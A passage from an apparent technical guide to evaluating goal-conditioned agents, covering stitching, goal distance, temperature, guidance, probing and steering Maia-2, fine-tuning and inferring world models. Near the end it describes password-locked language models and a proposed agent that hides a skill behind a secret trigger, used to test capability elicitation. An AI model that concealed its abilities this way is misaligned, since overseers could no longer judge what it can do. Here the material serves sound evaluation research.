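The mask also gives the agent more help than the picture does. It marks the object's position in the camera image and updates at every step as the arm moves, whereas the picture shows only what the object looks like. The agent doesn't have to recognise the object or find it among the others, so the command supplies part of the ability being tested, like the dictionary in a translation prompt. An evaluator could measure how much of the gain comes from the position by training another agent with both the picture and the object's coordinates.

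Wang and colleagues used an object detector that took a description in words to draw the mask, as something must in practice. With the detector's masks, the agent, which had been trained on exact masks, reached new objects 82% of the time when the object was alone on the table and 67% when two others were present. They attribute the drop to the detector, which marked the wrong object more often when there were more objects. The arm's policy was the same in both cases, so the evaluator should test the detector separately before concluding that the policy is at fault.

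Designers can also build a relation between goals into the network. On a flat table, if the arm, the object and the target all turn by 90 degrees around the same centre, the correct movement turns by 90 degrees too:

π(rotated state, rotated goal) = rotated π(state, goal)

*Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (Tangri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that satisfy this rule for eight evenly spaced rotations. In such a network, an example with a target to the east also teaches the matching movement to the north. With five recordings of a reaching task, this kind of network succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 57% for an ordinary network. With ten recordings the gap narrowed to 97% versus 90%, presumably because the extra recordings covered much of what the symmetry had supplied. In a task where the goal position hardly varied, an ordinary network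 did best.

The held-out quarter of the workspace is therefore a weak test for a network with rotation symmetry, since the network may treat a target there as a rotated version of a familiar one. The evaluator should instead hold out a range of distances from the centre of rotation. The symmetry must also fit the inputs. In Jung and colleagues' comparison, a network with built-in symmetry scored 35 points higher than plain imitation on held-out goals when it received exact positions, but only 12 points higher when it received camera images. When turning a pen to a held-out angle using camera images, it succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 50% for plain imitation.

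### Combine a familiar goal with a new starting point

No recorded walk leads from the hall to the study, but an agent could get there by following one walk to the kitchen and another from there to the study. Reaching a goal by joining parts of trajectories that never occurred together in training is called *stitching*. The movements and places all appear in the training data, and only the combination of state and command is new.

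Supervised learning from recordings gives no reason to expect the agent to reach the study from the hall. In the hall, the network has seen the command "kitchen" but never "study", so the Bayes formula for "study" is undefined there. The Bellman update can still give this command a value, because the second group of walks gives the step from kitchen to study a high value for the goal "study", and the update passes that value, slightly discounted, back to the step from hall to kitchen. This works only if training applies the goal "study" to walks that never went there, which relabelling does not do if it takes goals only from later in the same walk.

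The same problem affects returns, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that return-conditioned learning cannot stitch in general. Suppose half the recorded episodes earn 5 points before a halfway point and nothing after it, while the other half earn nothing before it and 5 after it. All of them pass through the same state halfway, so an agent could earn 10 by joining the two good halves. With a target of 5, an agent that earns 5 early has a remaining target of 0 and earns nothing more. No recorded episode starts with a target of 10, and because they all have a return of 5, the network cannot learn from them what a higher target means.

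Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, use two measures that separate stitching from ordinary success. Both average the success rate over recorded states s and goals g, and they differ only in where the goals come from:

- *In-distribution success* takes g from the future of the one policy that made the recording at s.
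- *Compositional success* takes g from the future of the behaviour policy β, which at every state acts like a randomly chosen one of the recorded policies that visit it.

For an agent starting in the hall, in-distribution success tests only the kitchen as a goal. Compositional success also tests the study, because β can switch from one group's behaviour to the other's in the kitchen. Since compositional success still includes the kitchen, an agent that can't stitch at all may get a respectable score. An evaluator should also report the result for the new start-goal pairs alone.

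Lawson and colleagues take these definitions from Ghugare and colleagues (2024), who found that policies trained by imitation do poorly when a test combines states and goals from different recordings. As a remedy, Ghugare and colleagues proposed grouping similar states and taking new goals from other recordings that pass through the same group. This method joins only two recordings at a time and needs a good measure of similarity.

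The newer method, TD-Aug, trains a second network to generate states that β could reach from s after action a. If M(s, a) stands for the distribution of these states, then

M(s, a) = (1 − γ) · next state + γ · M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action recorded there and γ is a discount factor. The second term uses the network's predictions for s′, which draw on every recording that passes through s′, so the generated states can lie beyond the end of the current recording. The method uses these states as goals for half the training examples. The policy still learns by imitating the same recorded actions, and only the commands attached to them change.

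Lawson and colleagues tested this on OGBench, a collection of simulated mazes, robot tasks and puzzles for agents that learn to reach goals from fixed recordings. In its stitching mazes, each recording covers at most four cells, but test goals can be on the far side of the maze. As a control, they generated extra goals from a network that had learned only where single recordings lead.

| Maze | Plain imitation | Extra goals from single recordings | Extra goals across recordings |
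|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 55% | 70% | 99% |
| Large | 26% | 28% | 97% |
| Giant | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| With random teleporters | 44% | 48% | 66% |

Average success rose from 31% to 79% with goals from across recordings but only to 37% with the control, which rules out the explanation that any additional training goals would have helped. The older remedy of grouping similar states reached 50%. Plain imitation therefore failed largely because training never paired those goals with those states, even though the recorded movements were good enough to cross the maze.

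A robot experiment supports this. Plain imitation succeeded in 44% of multi-step tasks when trained on long recordings, but only 13% when each recording contained a single step, such as moving one cube or pressing one button. Generated goals raised the 13% to 52%. With camera images of a maze, the gain was smaller, from 29% to 56%.

A Bellman update doesn't guarantee stitching in practice. One value-based method in the maze comparison averaged 35% success and never crossed the giant maze. Another crossed it 54% of the time but succeeded only 2% of the time in the maze with teleporters. The evaluator has to test for stitching even if the agent's training method allows it in theory.

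If an agent fails to go directly from hall to study, the evaluator can command the kitchen first and the study on arrival. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time on each part, and the parts are independent, it should complete the sequence about 81% of the time. If it does, but succeeds only 10% of the time with the direct command, it can make the whole journey and is failing because of the new pairing of start and goal. If it completes the sequence much less than 81% of the time, it may be arriving in the kitchen in a different state from those at the start of the second group of recordings, for instance facing the wrong way. Because the evaluator chose the intermediate goal, completing the sequence does not show that the agent can find a route by itself.

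### Ask for goals many steps away

Even when the data contains the right pairs, an agent can learn less from a command if the goal is far away. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) explain why in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*. They use the *conditional mutual information*, I(A; G | S), which measures how much the goal reveals about the next action once the state is known.

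Take a robot that moves three cubes to their places in any order, with all six orders equally common in the recordings. Before it starts, there are three equally likely choices for the first cube, which is an uncertainty of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Relabelling can take the goal from different points in the recording:

- After one cube, the goal shows which cube moved first, so it removes all 1.58 bits of uncertainty.
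- After two cubes, either of them could have moved first, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the goal removes 0.58 bits.
- After all three, the goal removes no uncertainty at all.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the information a goal gives about the first action never grows with the goal's distance if the recorded policy chose its actions from the current state alone. This information shrinks whenever different first actions lead through different situations to the same later state, either because several routes work or because the recorded policy corrected a mistake on the way. A network trained mostly on distant goals can then predict the recorded actions almost as well from the state alone, and may learn to neglect the goal input.

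If that is right, training on distant goals should also harm performance on near ones. An ordinary test can't isolate this effect, because distant goals also take more correct actions to reach. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a planner that knows the best route and gives the agent a series of nearby goals, always the same number of steps ahead. They kept the tasks the same and varied only the distance of the training goals. In four environments where a robot arm handles cubes and other objects, agents trained by imitation became much worse at reaching these nearby goals as training included more distant ones. Agents that also used a value function suffered less, since its estimates train the policy to use the goal even when the recorded actions don't.

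The researchers also changed the goal and state inputs slightly and measured how strongly the action responded to each. In networks trained on more distant goals, the goal accounted for a smaller share of the response, whether it was near or far. Replacing some training goals with unrelated states had a similar effect and lowered success for every method they tried. This matters for the explanation because an unrelated goal carries no information about the action, whatever its distance. The sensitivity measure describes only small changes around particular inputs, so it can't replace a direct test of whether the agent follows commands.

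To try to undo the damage, they then trained a teacher network on near goals only, and trained the main network to respond to changes in the state as the teacher did. The main network's response to the goal also became stronger. Average success rose from 4% to 30% in the task with three cubes and from 40% to 57% in the task with two. The recordings were the same, so they contained useful information that the original network had not learned. In the large point maze, success did not improve (85% before, 83% after), which suggests that the problem depends on the task as well as on distance.

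An evaluator can use a similar planner or place the intermediate goals by hand. If the agent fails at a distant goal but succeeds with a series of near ones, it can make the movements but doesn't choose them correctly when given only the distant goal. If it also fails with near goals, it may lack the skill, or the goal may have little effect on its actions. To tell these apart, the evaluator can command two near goals in opposite directions from the same state and compare the actions.

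### Compare results goal by goal

A benchmark average can hide which goals an agent reaches. In OGBench, each environment has five test goals, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Zhou and colleagues average their OGBench results over the five goals, the last three saved versions of each network and eight separately trained networks. Averaging over saved versions prevents a researcher from reporting only the luckiest one.

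An average of 20% across five goals could mean that the agent always reaches one goal and never the other four, or that it reaches each goal one time in five. With three cubes, the original network averaged 4%. On the easiest of the five goals, which requires moving only one cube, it succeeded 18% of the time. That goal contributes 18/5, or 3.6 points, to the average, so the network almost never succeeded at the other four. The improved network succeeded 74% of the time on the easiest goal, which accounts for only about half of its 30% average, so it had also learned some of the harder goals.

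When an agent never reaches a goal, the goal may be impossible or the agent may have missed it. Comparing agents can settle which is true. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, built a benchmark called CraftaxGC from a game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and explores dungeons. Its full version has 512 goals and a simpler version has 136. The goals range from collecting one piece of wood to making a diamond pickaxe. Because the game creates a new world for every episode, each goal is a condition that many states can meet, rather than a particular state. The program can check this condition from what the agent observes.

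An ordinary agent receives the goal as an input. An agent called LEO instead has a network that estimates values for all goals at once, and it uses every step of experience to update its estimates for every goal. In a comparison of the two, LEO did better on selected hard goals but could do worse on easy ones.

If one agent reaches a goal, the goal is possible, so impossibility can't explain the other agent's failure. For example, if LEO sometimes makes a diamond pickaxe and the ordinary agent never does, the ordinary agent failed at something the game allows. Matthews and colleagues explain that training commands every goal equally often, but commanding a hard goal teaches the agent little if every attempt fails. An agent may reach the hard goal by accident while pursuing another one, and LEO learns from the accident while an agent that updates only the commanded goal does not. Counting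 how often training commanded a goal can therefore overstate how well it prepared the agent for that goal. The evaluator should also count how often the agent reached the goal during training, whatever the command was.

LEO's failures on easy goals have a different cause. Its network processes the state without receiving the evaluator's chosen goal as an input, so it has to divide its capacity among all 512 goals. Matthews and colleagues combined the two designs, using LEO to guide an ordinary goal-conditioned network until that network had successes of its own to learn from. The combined agent did well on the hard goals without losing the easy ones, so the ordinary network had failed on the hard goals because it lacked useful examples, not because its design made them unreachable.

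If no agent reaches a goal, comparing them can't show whether the goal is possible, since they may all have failed for the same reason. A person or a scripted program may still show that it is. The evaluator can also start the agent close to success, for example with all the materials for the pickaxe already collected. If the agent then makes the pickaxe, it can carry out the last step on command, and the evaluator can look for the missing ability in the earlier steps.

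## Look for ability that the input does not bring out

The tests so far change only the command or the starting situation. Even if every command gives a poor result, the network may still contain what it needs for a better one. An evaluator can look for this ability by changing how the agent gets from its inputs to its actions. It makes sense to start with the changes that add the least from outside, because a success is then easier to credit to the agent.

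### Choose actions differently

A network that outputs a probability for each action doesn't settle how the agent should pick one. The *temperature* τ adjusts this choice:

p_τ(a) ∝ p(a)^(1/τ)

At temperature τ = 1, the agent chooses actions with the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures favour the more likely actions, and near 0 the agent always takes the most probable one.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three chess models on Lichess games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The models have no rating input through which a tester could request stronger play. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models played at about 1500, well above every player in their training data. The 1500 model did not exceed its training limit.

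The effect resembles a vote. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the other 60% spread evenly over ten worse moves, so that each worse move has a probability of 6%. A model that has learned these probabilities plays the best move 40% of the time at τ = 1, 82% at τ = 0.5 and always at a temperature near 0. At τ = 1, a perfect imitator's average score is the average of the scores of the players it imitates, so it can't outscore the best of them. Zhang and colleagues prove this limit for the case where every player contributes equally in every position.

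A vote helps only when people make different mistakes. At the maze junction, the agent told to collect the coin turns left 60% of the time, and left is the worse choice. Lowering the temperature makes it always turn left, which cuts its success rate from 30% to 10%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a lack of variety was also the problem for their third model, whose training data had less varied moves in common positions than the other two datasets.

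Lowering the temperature of the first model raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. It chose the engine's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. The players in the data already made these moves, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. A later paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), calls this kind of improvement skill denoising and distinguishes it from skill selection and skill generalization.

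### Strengthen the command

The exponent w that made the agent at the junction turn right more often also works for goals. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this technique, called *guidance*, on goal-conditioned agents. With w = 0 the agent ignores the goal and imitates the recordings, and with w = 1 it acts as an ordinary goal-conditioned agent. Values above 1 exaggerate the goal's effect on what the agent does.

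Robot actions are continuous, so the networks in this work don't list a probability for each action. They start from random numbers and turn them into an action over several small steps. At each step the program asks the network for a correction with the goal and another with the goal left blank, and combines them:

correction = (1 − w) · (correction without goal) + w · (correction with goal)

If the network would shift a movement 2 cm to the right without the goal and 5 cm with it, w = 3 shifts it 11 cm. That is larger than either of the network's own outputs, which is why strong guidance can push an agent outside its training data. The table gives success rates on some of OGBench's simulated tasks, averaged over several trained networks.

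| Task | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Giant maze, moving a point | 4% | 30% |
| One cube, from camera images | 13% | 37% |
| Medium maze, humanoid body | 8% | 19% |
| Maze with teleporters, moving a point | 46% | 41% |
| Two cubes, from camera images | 10% | 7% |
| 4×4 button puzzle | 0% | 0% |

An evaluator who tried only ordinary commands would have reported that the agent almost never crosses the giant maze. The two drops are no larger than the variation between trained networks. The zeros for the puzzle are less informative than they look, because guidance can only amplify a preference that the goal already produces.

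Guidance can also lower success rates. Frans and colleagues used it at both levels of agents that choose an intermediate goal and then pursue it. Success rose from 23% to 64% for the humanoid in the medium maze but fell from 75% to 57% for the point in the large one. Their theory guarantees, under ideal conditions, that any w does at least as well as plain imitation, but not that w = 3 beats w = 1. The evaluator therefore has to try several values and confirm the best one in fresh episodes.

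Some guidance comes from outside the agent. *DynaGuide* (2025) adds a separate network that predicts what a robot's action will lead to, compares the prediction with pictures of wanted and unwanted outcomes, and pushes the action towards the wanted ones. This lets a user express an exception, which a single goal picture can't. But a robot that succeeds only with this help relies on the separate network's knowledge of consequences. *ReGuide* (2026) trains its prediction network on the policy's own successful and failed attempts, so that knowledge comes from the same robot's experience, but the policy still did not have it when it acted alone.

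### Search for a better command

Sometimes a good command exists and the usual procedure doesn't find it. This can happen with *behavioural foundation models*, agents that train without a particular task and later accept any reward function as their task. Their command is a vector z, a list of numbers. During training, the agent learns a list of features φ(s) for each state and learns, for each z, to maximise the reward φ(s) · z. Given a new reward function r, a regression picks the z that matches it best:

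r(s) ≈ φ(s) · z

Part of the request can get lost in this step. If the features describe how fast a simulated body moves but contain almost nothing about the height of its head, a request to walk with the head low becomes a request to walk.

Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, froze the weights of four such models and searched for better values of z. One of their methods, LoLA, works like this:

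1. Start from the z that the regression picked.
2. Draw several vectors close to it and run the agent with each one from the same state.
3. Move z towards the vectors that earned more than the others, and repeat.

On 45 tasks with a simulated humanoid, performance rose by about 40% within 20 episodes. On simpler bodies it rose by about 10% in the same time and by up to 30% later. The frozen networks could therefore already produce better behaviour than they did with the z found by regression. Each z is an ordinary command, so these gains count towards V*, the best conditioned performance over all commands.

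To find the source of the shortfall, the researchers also searched for the z that earned the most under the approximate reward φ(s) · z, using only recorded data. This helped, even though training should have made the original z the best choice for that reward, so training had left some of the policies short of their best. Searching with the true reward helped more, so the regression had also lost part of the request.

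An evaluator should report a search's requirements and drawbacks. LoLA needs a simulator that can restart from any state the agent has visited. Sikchi and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need one, but its performance dropped at first on some tasks. The two methods often reached similar scores with quite different vectors, so an ability does not correspond to a single z. Maia-2 also turns each of its rating bands into a learned vector. An evaluator could search between and beyond these vectors for one that makes the model play better than it does with the top band's vector.

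### What Maia-2 represents at a low rating

None of these methods involves looking inside the network. Jiao and colleagues looked inside Maia-2 in *Playing Dumb* to find out why it plays worse when the rating input is low. A low rating might make the network represent what is happening on the board less accurately, or it might leave that representation intact and change how the network uses it to choose a move.

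They selected positions where the rating clearly matters. They started with Lichess games that Stockfish had evaluated and kept the 2.28 million positions where Maia-2 chooses a poor move at low ratings, then switches to Stockfish's best move at some higher rating and stays with it. Of these, they kept the roughly 1.15 million where the move at the lowest rating is a blunder, one that reduces the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. They always recorded Maia-2's most probable move, so a lower temperature would not have changed their results.

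To measure knowledge, they defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the board. Of these, 128 are about whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The others cover the safety of kings and queens, forks and pins, and features such as open files. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-rating moves dealt with at least one concept that the low-rating moves did not.

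A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a fact from a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept, each rating band and each of the network's two transformer blocks. Half the examples contained the concept, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probes averaged 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across ratings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others. Even those trained at the highest rating and tested at the lowest were right about 93% of the time.

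The measured knowledge therefore doesn't disappear at low ratings. Maia-2's design makes this less surprising, because the network first processes the board without the rating and carries the result forward through both blocks. The rating only changes how the blocks combine parts of that result. The concepts tested are facts about the current position, so the study did not measure whether a low rating affects planning several moves ahead.

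Being able to read a fact from a network also doesn't show that the network uses it, because some facts can be read even from an untrained network. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained probes to identify what stands on each square of the board. The probes were right for 99.6% of squares with the trained model and for 74.7% with an untrained network of the same design. To find out whether a fact could influence the action, the evaluator has to change something in the network and see what the agent does.

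### Steer the activations

*Steering* changes a network's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Jiao and colleagues trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite Maia-2's activations as a combination of a few features out of 16,384. For each concept, they found the features that best separated positions with the concept from positions without it. They then multiplied the strongest of these features by a factor between 2 and 20, converted the result back into activations, and ran the rest of Maia-2 to get its move.

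For ratings below 1200, this steering raised Maia-2's share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying randomly chosen features in the same way gave 16.3%, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the gain. Probes trained before the steering could still read the concepts about as accurately afterwards, with an average change of 0.86 percentage points.

The steering gives the network a hint. If the right move in a position depends on noticing a threatened knight, the evaluator amplifies the features for that threat, much as a teacher might tell a pupil to look at the knight. Finding the move is easier with the hint than without it. So the experiment shows that Maia-2 at a low rating can often act on a threat once the features for that threat are amplified.

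Karvonen got his earlier result without any such hint about the position. His model learned to predict the text of 16 million human games and has no rating input. Human players of different strengths choose different moves, so estimating the players' strength helps the model predict the text. Probes trained to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 were right 90.5% of the time with the trained model, compared with 69.3% with an untrained one.

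Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. He added the resulting *skill vector* to the activations at every step. The model played 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish at its weakest level. The table counts a draw as half a win.

| Start of the game | Skill vector subtracted | Untouched | Skill vector added |
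|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

A model that predicts the next move in a game full of senseless moves is likely to predict more of them. The skill probe supports this explanation, since it classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as the work of weak players. The random openings acted as an unintended instruction to play badly, so an evaluator who tested the model only from random positions would have greatly underestimated its ability.

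In normal games the vector added little. Karvonen suggests that the model already had little room to improve, since it was trained on games by players stronger than itself. He reports the best result from several strengths and layers, which can exaggerate a small gain. Even with the vector, the model did much worse after random openings than in normal games. Those positions may be harder to play, or the vector may correct only part of the model's estimate. The large drops from subtracting the vector are weaker evidence, because damaging good play is much easier than improving it.

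### Retrain the output layer

The last layer of Maia-2 scores each move as a weighted sum of 1,024 numbers from the rest of the network. Jiao and colleagues froze everything before this layer, which holds 8.2% of the network's weights, and retrained it separately for each of the 71 concepts with enough examples. Each new layer could reweight what the network had already computed about a position, but it had no other access to the board. The correct answer was the best move, which Maia-2 already found at its highest rating.

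The table gives the share of best moves on positions held out of the training.

| Rating band | Untouched | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

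At ratings where Maia-2 had originally chosen a worse move, the share of blunders fell from 52.5% to 8.0%.

The new layers might have memorised how to correct low-rating activations, since their training included every rating. To rule this out, the researchers trained another set of layers on activations from the highest rating only. These still found the best move 80.0% of the time below 1200, and in every band they came within 2.9 percentage points of the layers trained on all ratings. The low-rating activations must therefore hold much of the same information as the highest-rating ones, in nearly the same form.

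The improvement was also specific to the concept each layer was trained on, rather than a general gain in chess skill. When Jiao and colleagues tested layers on concepts they had not been trained on, the layers did worse on average than the untouched network from 1200 upwards.

The same control also shows a weakness of the method. Each layer was given only positions where its concept decided the right move. A layer for threatened knights could therefore score well by learning to rescue the knight whenever it is in danger, without learning when something else matters more. In real games, somebody would also have to choose the right layer for each position. A useful further test would use positions where the knight is in danger and the best move is to leave it there. If the layer still rescues the knight, it has learned a rule of thumb, and its score overstates how well the network can judge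 a position.

### What the choice of positions leaves open

Jiao and colleagues kept a position only if Maia-2 already found the right move when given a higher rating as its command, so it was clear before the retraining that the network could find that move. The experiment shows that a low score under one command can miss ability that the network still has. It doesn't show that Maia-2 can do more than its best command brings out.

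We can't answer that question from the results for strong settings either. At settings between 1800 and 1999, retraining raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 91.2%. At 2000 and above, retraining can't improve accuracy, because the researchers selected only positions where the original network already finds the best move at those settings.

The selection also lowers accuracy at the other end of the scale. The lowest setting blunders in every selected position, so its accuracy is 0%. The band below 1200 averages that setting with the next one, so its 14.4% implies about 29% at ratings from 1100 to 1199. The original network would do much better at both settings in ordinary positions, many of which have an obvious good move. The rise to 82.8% therefore doesn't measure how many rating points the retraining would add in a real game.

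To look for ability beyond the top setting, an evaluator could collect positions where Maia-2 chooses the wrong move at every rating, and retrain the output layer on the engine's moves for some of them. If the new layer found the best move in the remaining positions, the network would have computed something useful that no rating brings out. But because the training answers would come from the engine instead of Maia-2, it would be harder to rule out that the retraining had taught the layer something new.

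### Retrain the whole network

Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. It can bring out an ability that every gentler method misses, but its results are the hardest to interpret.

Failure after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the ability was absent, because the training can destroy it. Sikchi and colleagues compared their search for a better z with methods that updated the whole policy network from the same starting point. Those methods made the agents worse at first. The humanoid lost its original performance within a few steps and did not regain it quickly. An evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that the agent could not improve, although a better z improved its performance by 40%.

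Success after fine-tuning is ambiguous too, because fine-tuning can teach a skill the agent did not have. One check is to give the agent many attempts before fine-tuning. If it already succeeds occasionally, fine-tuning may only have made it more reliable. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, ran this check on a language model that answers questions with a search tool. On the hardest questions, the model has to use the result of one search to decide what to search for next. They gave the model 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions and counted how many it answered correctly at least once.

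| Training | Questions answered at least once |
|---|---|
| None | 77 |
| Imitation of expert solutions | 73 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same 200 problems | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning added new capabilities here, but the evidence is thin. The trained model answered five questions that the original model never did, and missed one that the original had answered. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. Even if the original model had a 1% chance of getting a question right, it would miss it in all 64 attempts more often than not. The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is better supported. The model trained with reinforcement learning answered nine questions that the model trained by imitation did not, and missed only one that the imitation model answered.

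When game-playing agents and robots get repeated attempts, their results need to be compared with chance. In Chen and colleagues' key-and-door task, random movement succeeded 3.1% of the time, so 64 random attempts would include at least one success about 87% of the time. One success in 64 attempts is therefore no sign of ability in that task. The evaluator should give a randomly acting agent the same number of attempts and look for a clear difference.

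### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A sceptic can object that all these experiments measure the evaluator's contribution. The evaluator has to supply the right moves to retrain the layer, and a network that can learn those moves from examples may not have been able to choose them before. On this view, the 82.8% measures the ability of the retrained network, not ability the original network already had.

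The objection is stronger when the intervention adds more information. A temperature or a value of w is a single number and can't contain a route through a maze, so the rise from 4% to 30% in the giant maze must come from what the network had learned. A searched z can add more, because it holds up to a few hundred numbers and the search gets feedback from many trial runs. But the frozen policy still has to turn those numbers into coordinated movements, which is the difficult part of controlling a humanoid. A retrained output layer can add more still, because it has far more adjustable weights and learns from correct answers. With full fine-tuning, the objection can be answered only by experiment.

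The most direct experiment applies the same intervention to a network that should lack the ability, most simply an untrained copy. Suppose retraining the output layer of an untrained Maia-2 led it to choose the best move 20% of the time, compared with 82.8% for the trained model. Most of the gain would then depend on what Maia-2 had learned before the retraining. If the untrained copy also reached 80%, the retraining would have taught the moves.

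A harder test would use a copy trained only on games by weak players. Its training data would cover the rules and common patterns but include little strong play. If retraining helped this copy just as much, the improvement would require only the basic knowledge that weak players' games provide, not Maia-2's training on games by high-rated players.

Evaluators can also check a method on agents whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with password-locked models, which are language models trained to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password, to see how much of the hidden ability each method recovered without the password. With the maze agent, an evaluator could train one copy to open doors only when the command includes a secret extra number, and another copy on recordings without any doors. If only the first copy then gets through the doors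 when the method is applied, the method is revealing an ability. If both copies get through, the method is teaching it. A method that passes this test may still fail elsewhere, because an ability hidden on purpose may be easier to recover than one that ordinary training left unused.

The dispute over whether the ability was already there matters less when an evaluator wants to know what other people could get an agent to do. The evaluator then mainly needs to know how much work the change takes. If 20 episodes of searching or a short retraining of one layer produces a much stronger agent, anyone with access to the weights can have that agent. The origin of the ability matters when the evaluator wants to explain a poor score or predict what the agent will do if nobody changes it.

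## Use choices between goals to learn what the agent knows

An evaluator can also use a goal input to test what an agent has learned about its environment. Suppose a maze has a door that sticks, and the evaluator wants to know whether the agent has learned how often the door opens. The evaluator can offer two goals, one that is easy to reach if the door usually opens and one that is easy to reach if it usually stays shut, and see which the agent pursues. The evaluator doesn't need to access or change the network to do this.

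Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently competent agent's choices between goals reveal how its environment works. They define a *world model* as an estimate, with limited error, of each transition probability, which is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Their proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, can get from any state to any other, and doesn't choose its actions at random.

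### Goals with several parts

The simplest goal in the proof is a condition that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A *composite goal* combines these conditions in sequence, as alternatives, or both. In one example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of conditions in its longest sequence. If the repair takes six steps and reporting the fault counts as one step, the depth is 6.

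The proof also needs a measure of competence. An agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every composite goal up to a certain depth,

chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) · chance that the best possible agent succeeds

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 must achieve it at least 30% of the time.

### Five pushes at one door

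Suppose the door really opens on 60% of pushes. The evaluator gives the agent a composite goal with two alternatives:

- step left first, then push the door five times in total and get through at most k times
- step right first, then push the door five times in total and get through more than k times

The agent has no time limit and returns to the door between pushes. Its first step commits it to one of the incompatible alternatives, so the evaluator can stop the episode after that step, raise k by 1, and offer the choice again.

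| k | Best chance after stepping left | Best chance after stepping right | First step of a perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | right |
| 1 | 9% | 91% | right |
| 2 | 32% | 68% | right |
| 3 | 66% | 34% | left |

The agent switches at k = 3, so the questions stop there. Dividing by the number of pushes gives an estimate of 3/5, or 0.6. The exact match is lucky, because any probability between 0.5 and about 0.69 would have produced the same switch. (The published algorithm subtracts a half before dividing, which gives 0.5 here.)

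An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 still has to step right at k = 2, because stepping left succeeds at most 32% of the time, less than half of 68%. At k = 3 it may step either way, since 34% is just over half of 66%. It therefore switches at k = 3 or k = 4, and the estimate is 0.6 or 0.8. Repeating the questions for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the maze.

### How accurate the estimate is

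For a transition probability p and goals of depth d, Richens and colleagues prove that

error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each push adds two conditions, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the first step adds one more, so depth 51 corresponds to 25 pushes. For p = 0.5 at this depth, the error is at most 0.10 (√(0.5/50)) for a perfect agent and about 0.14 (√(0.5/25)) for an agent with a failure rate of 0.5.

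Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 can have an error of at most 0.10 if that rate applies to goals up to depth 501. An agent can therefore fail most long tasks and still need accurate knowledge to succeed as often as it does. The bound is less useful for rare events. For p = 0.01 and depth 51, a perfect agent's error can be 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may not distinguish a rare event from an impossible one.

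### Why one-step goals reveal no probabilities

Suppose the agent can push or kick a door, and the evaluator commands the agent to be on the other side at the next step. If a perfect agent pushes, pushing works at least as often as kicking. The agent would make the same choice whether both work 1% of the time or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that choices between such one-step goals put no limit on any transition probability. The longer goals work because they let the evaluator compare an action's successes with its own failures.

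Watching an agent do one ordinary task has a similar limitation. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the best policy for such a task carries n · log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions, for an observer who initially knows nothing about it. For a maze with 100 cells and four moves, that is 200 bits, or two bits per cell, which is just enough to identify the best move in each cell.

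The method needs longer goals, so it works only with agents whose input can express sequences and alternatives. An evaluator cannot put the question about the door to an agent that accepts only a coordinate, a picture or a target return. Agents that accept longer goals exist, and some handle combinations of conditions that were not in their training.

### Testing the method on agents that break its assumption

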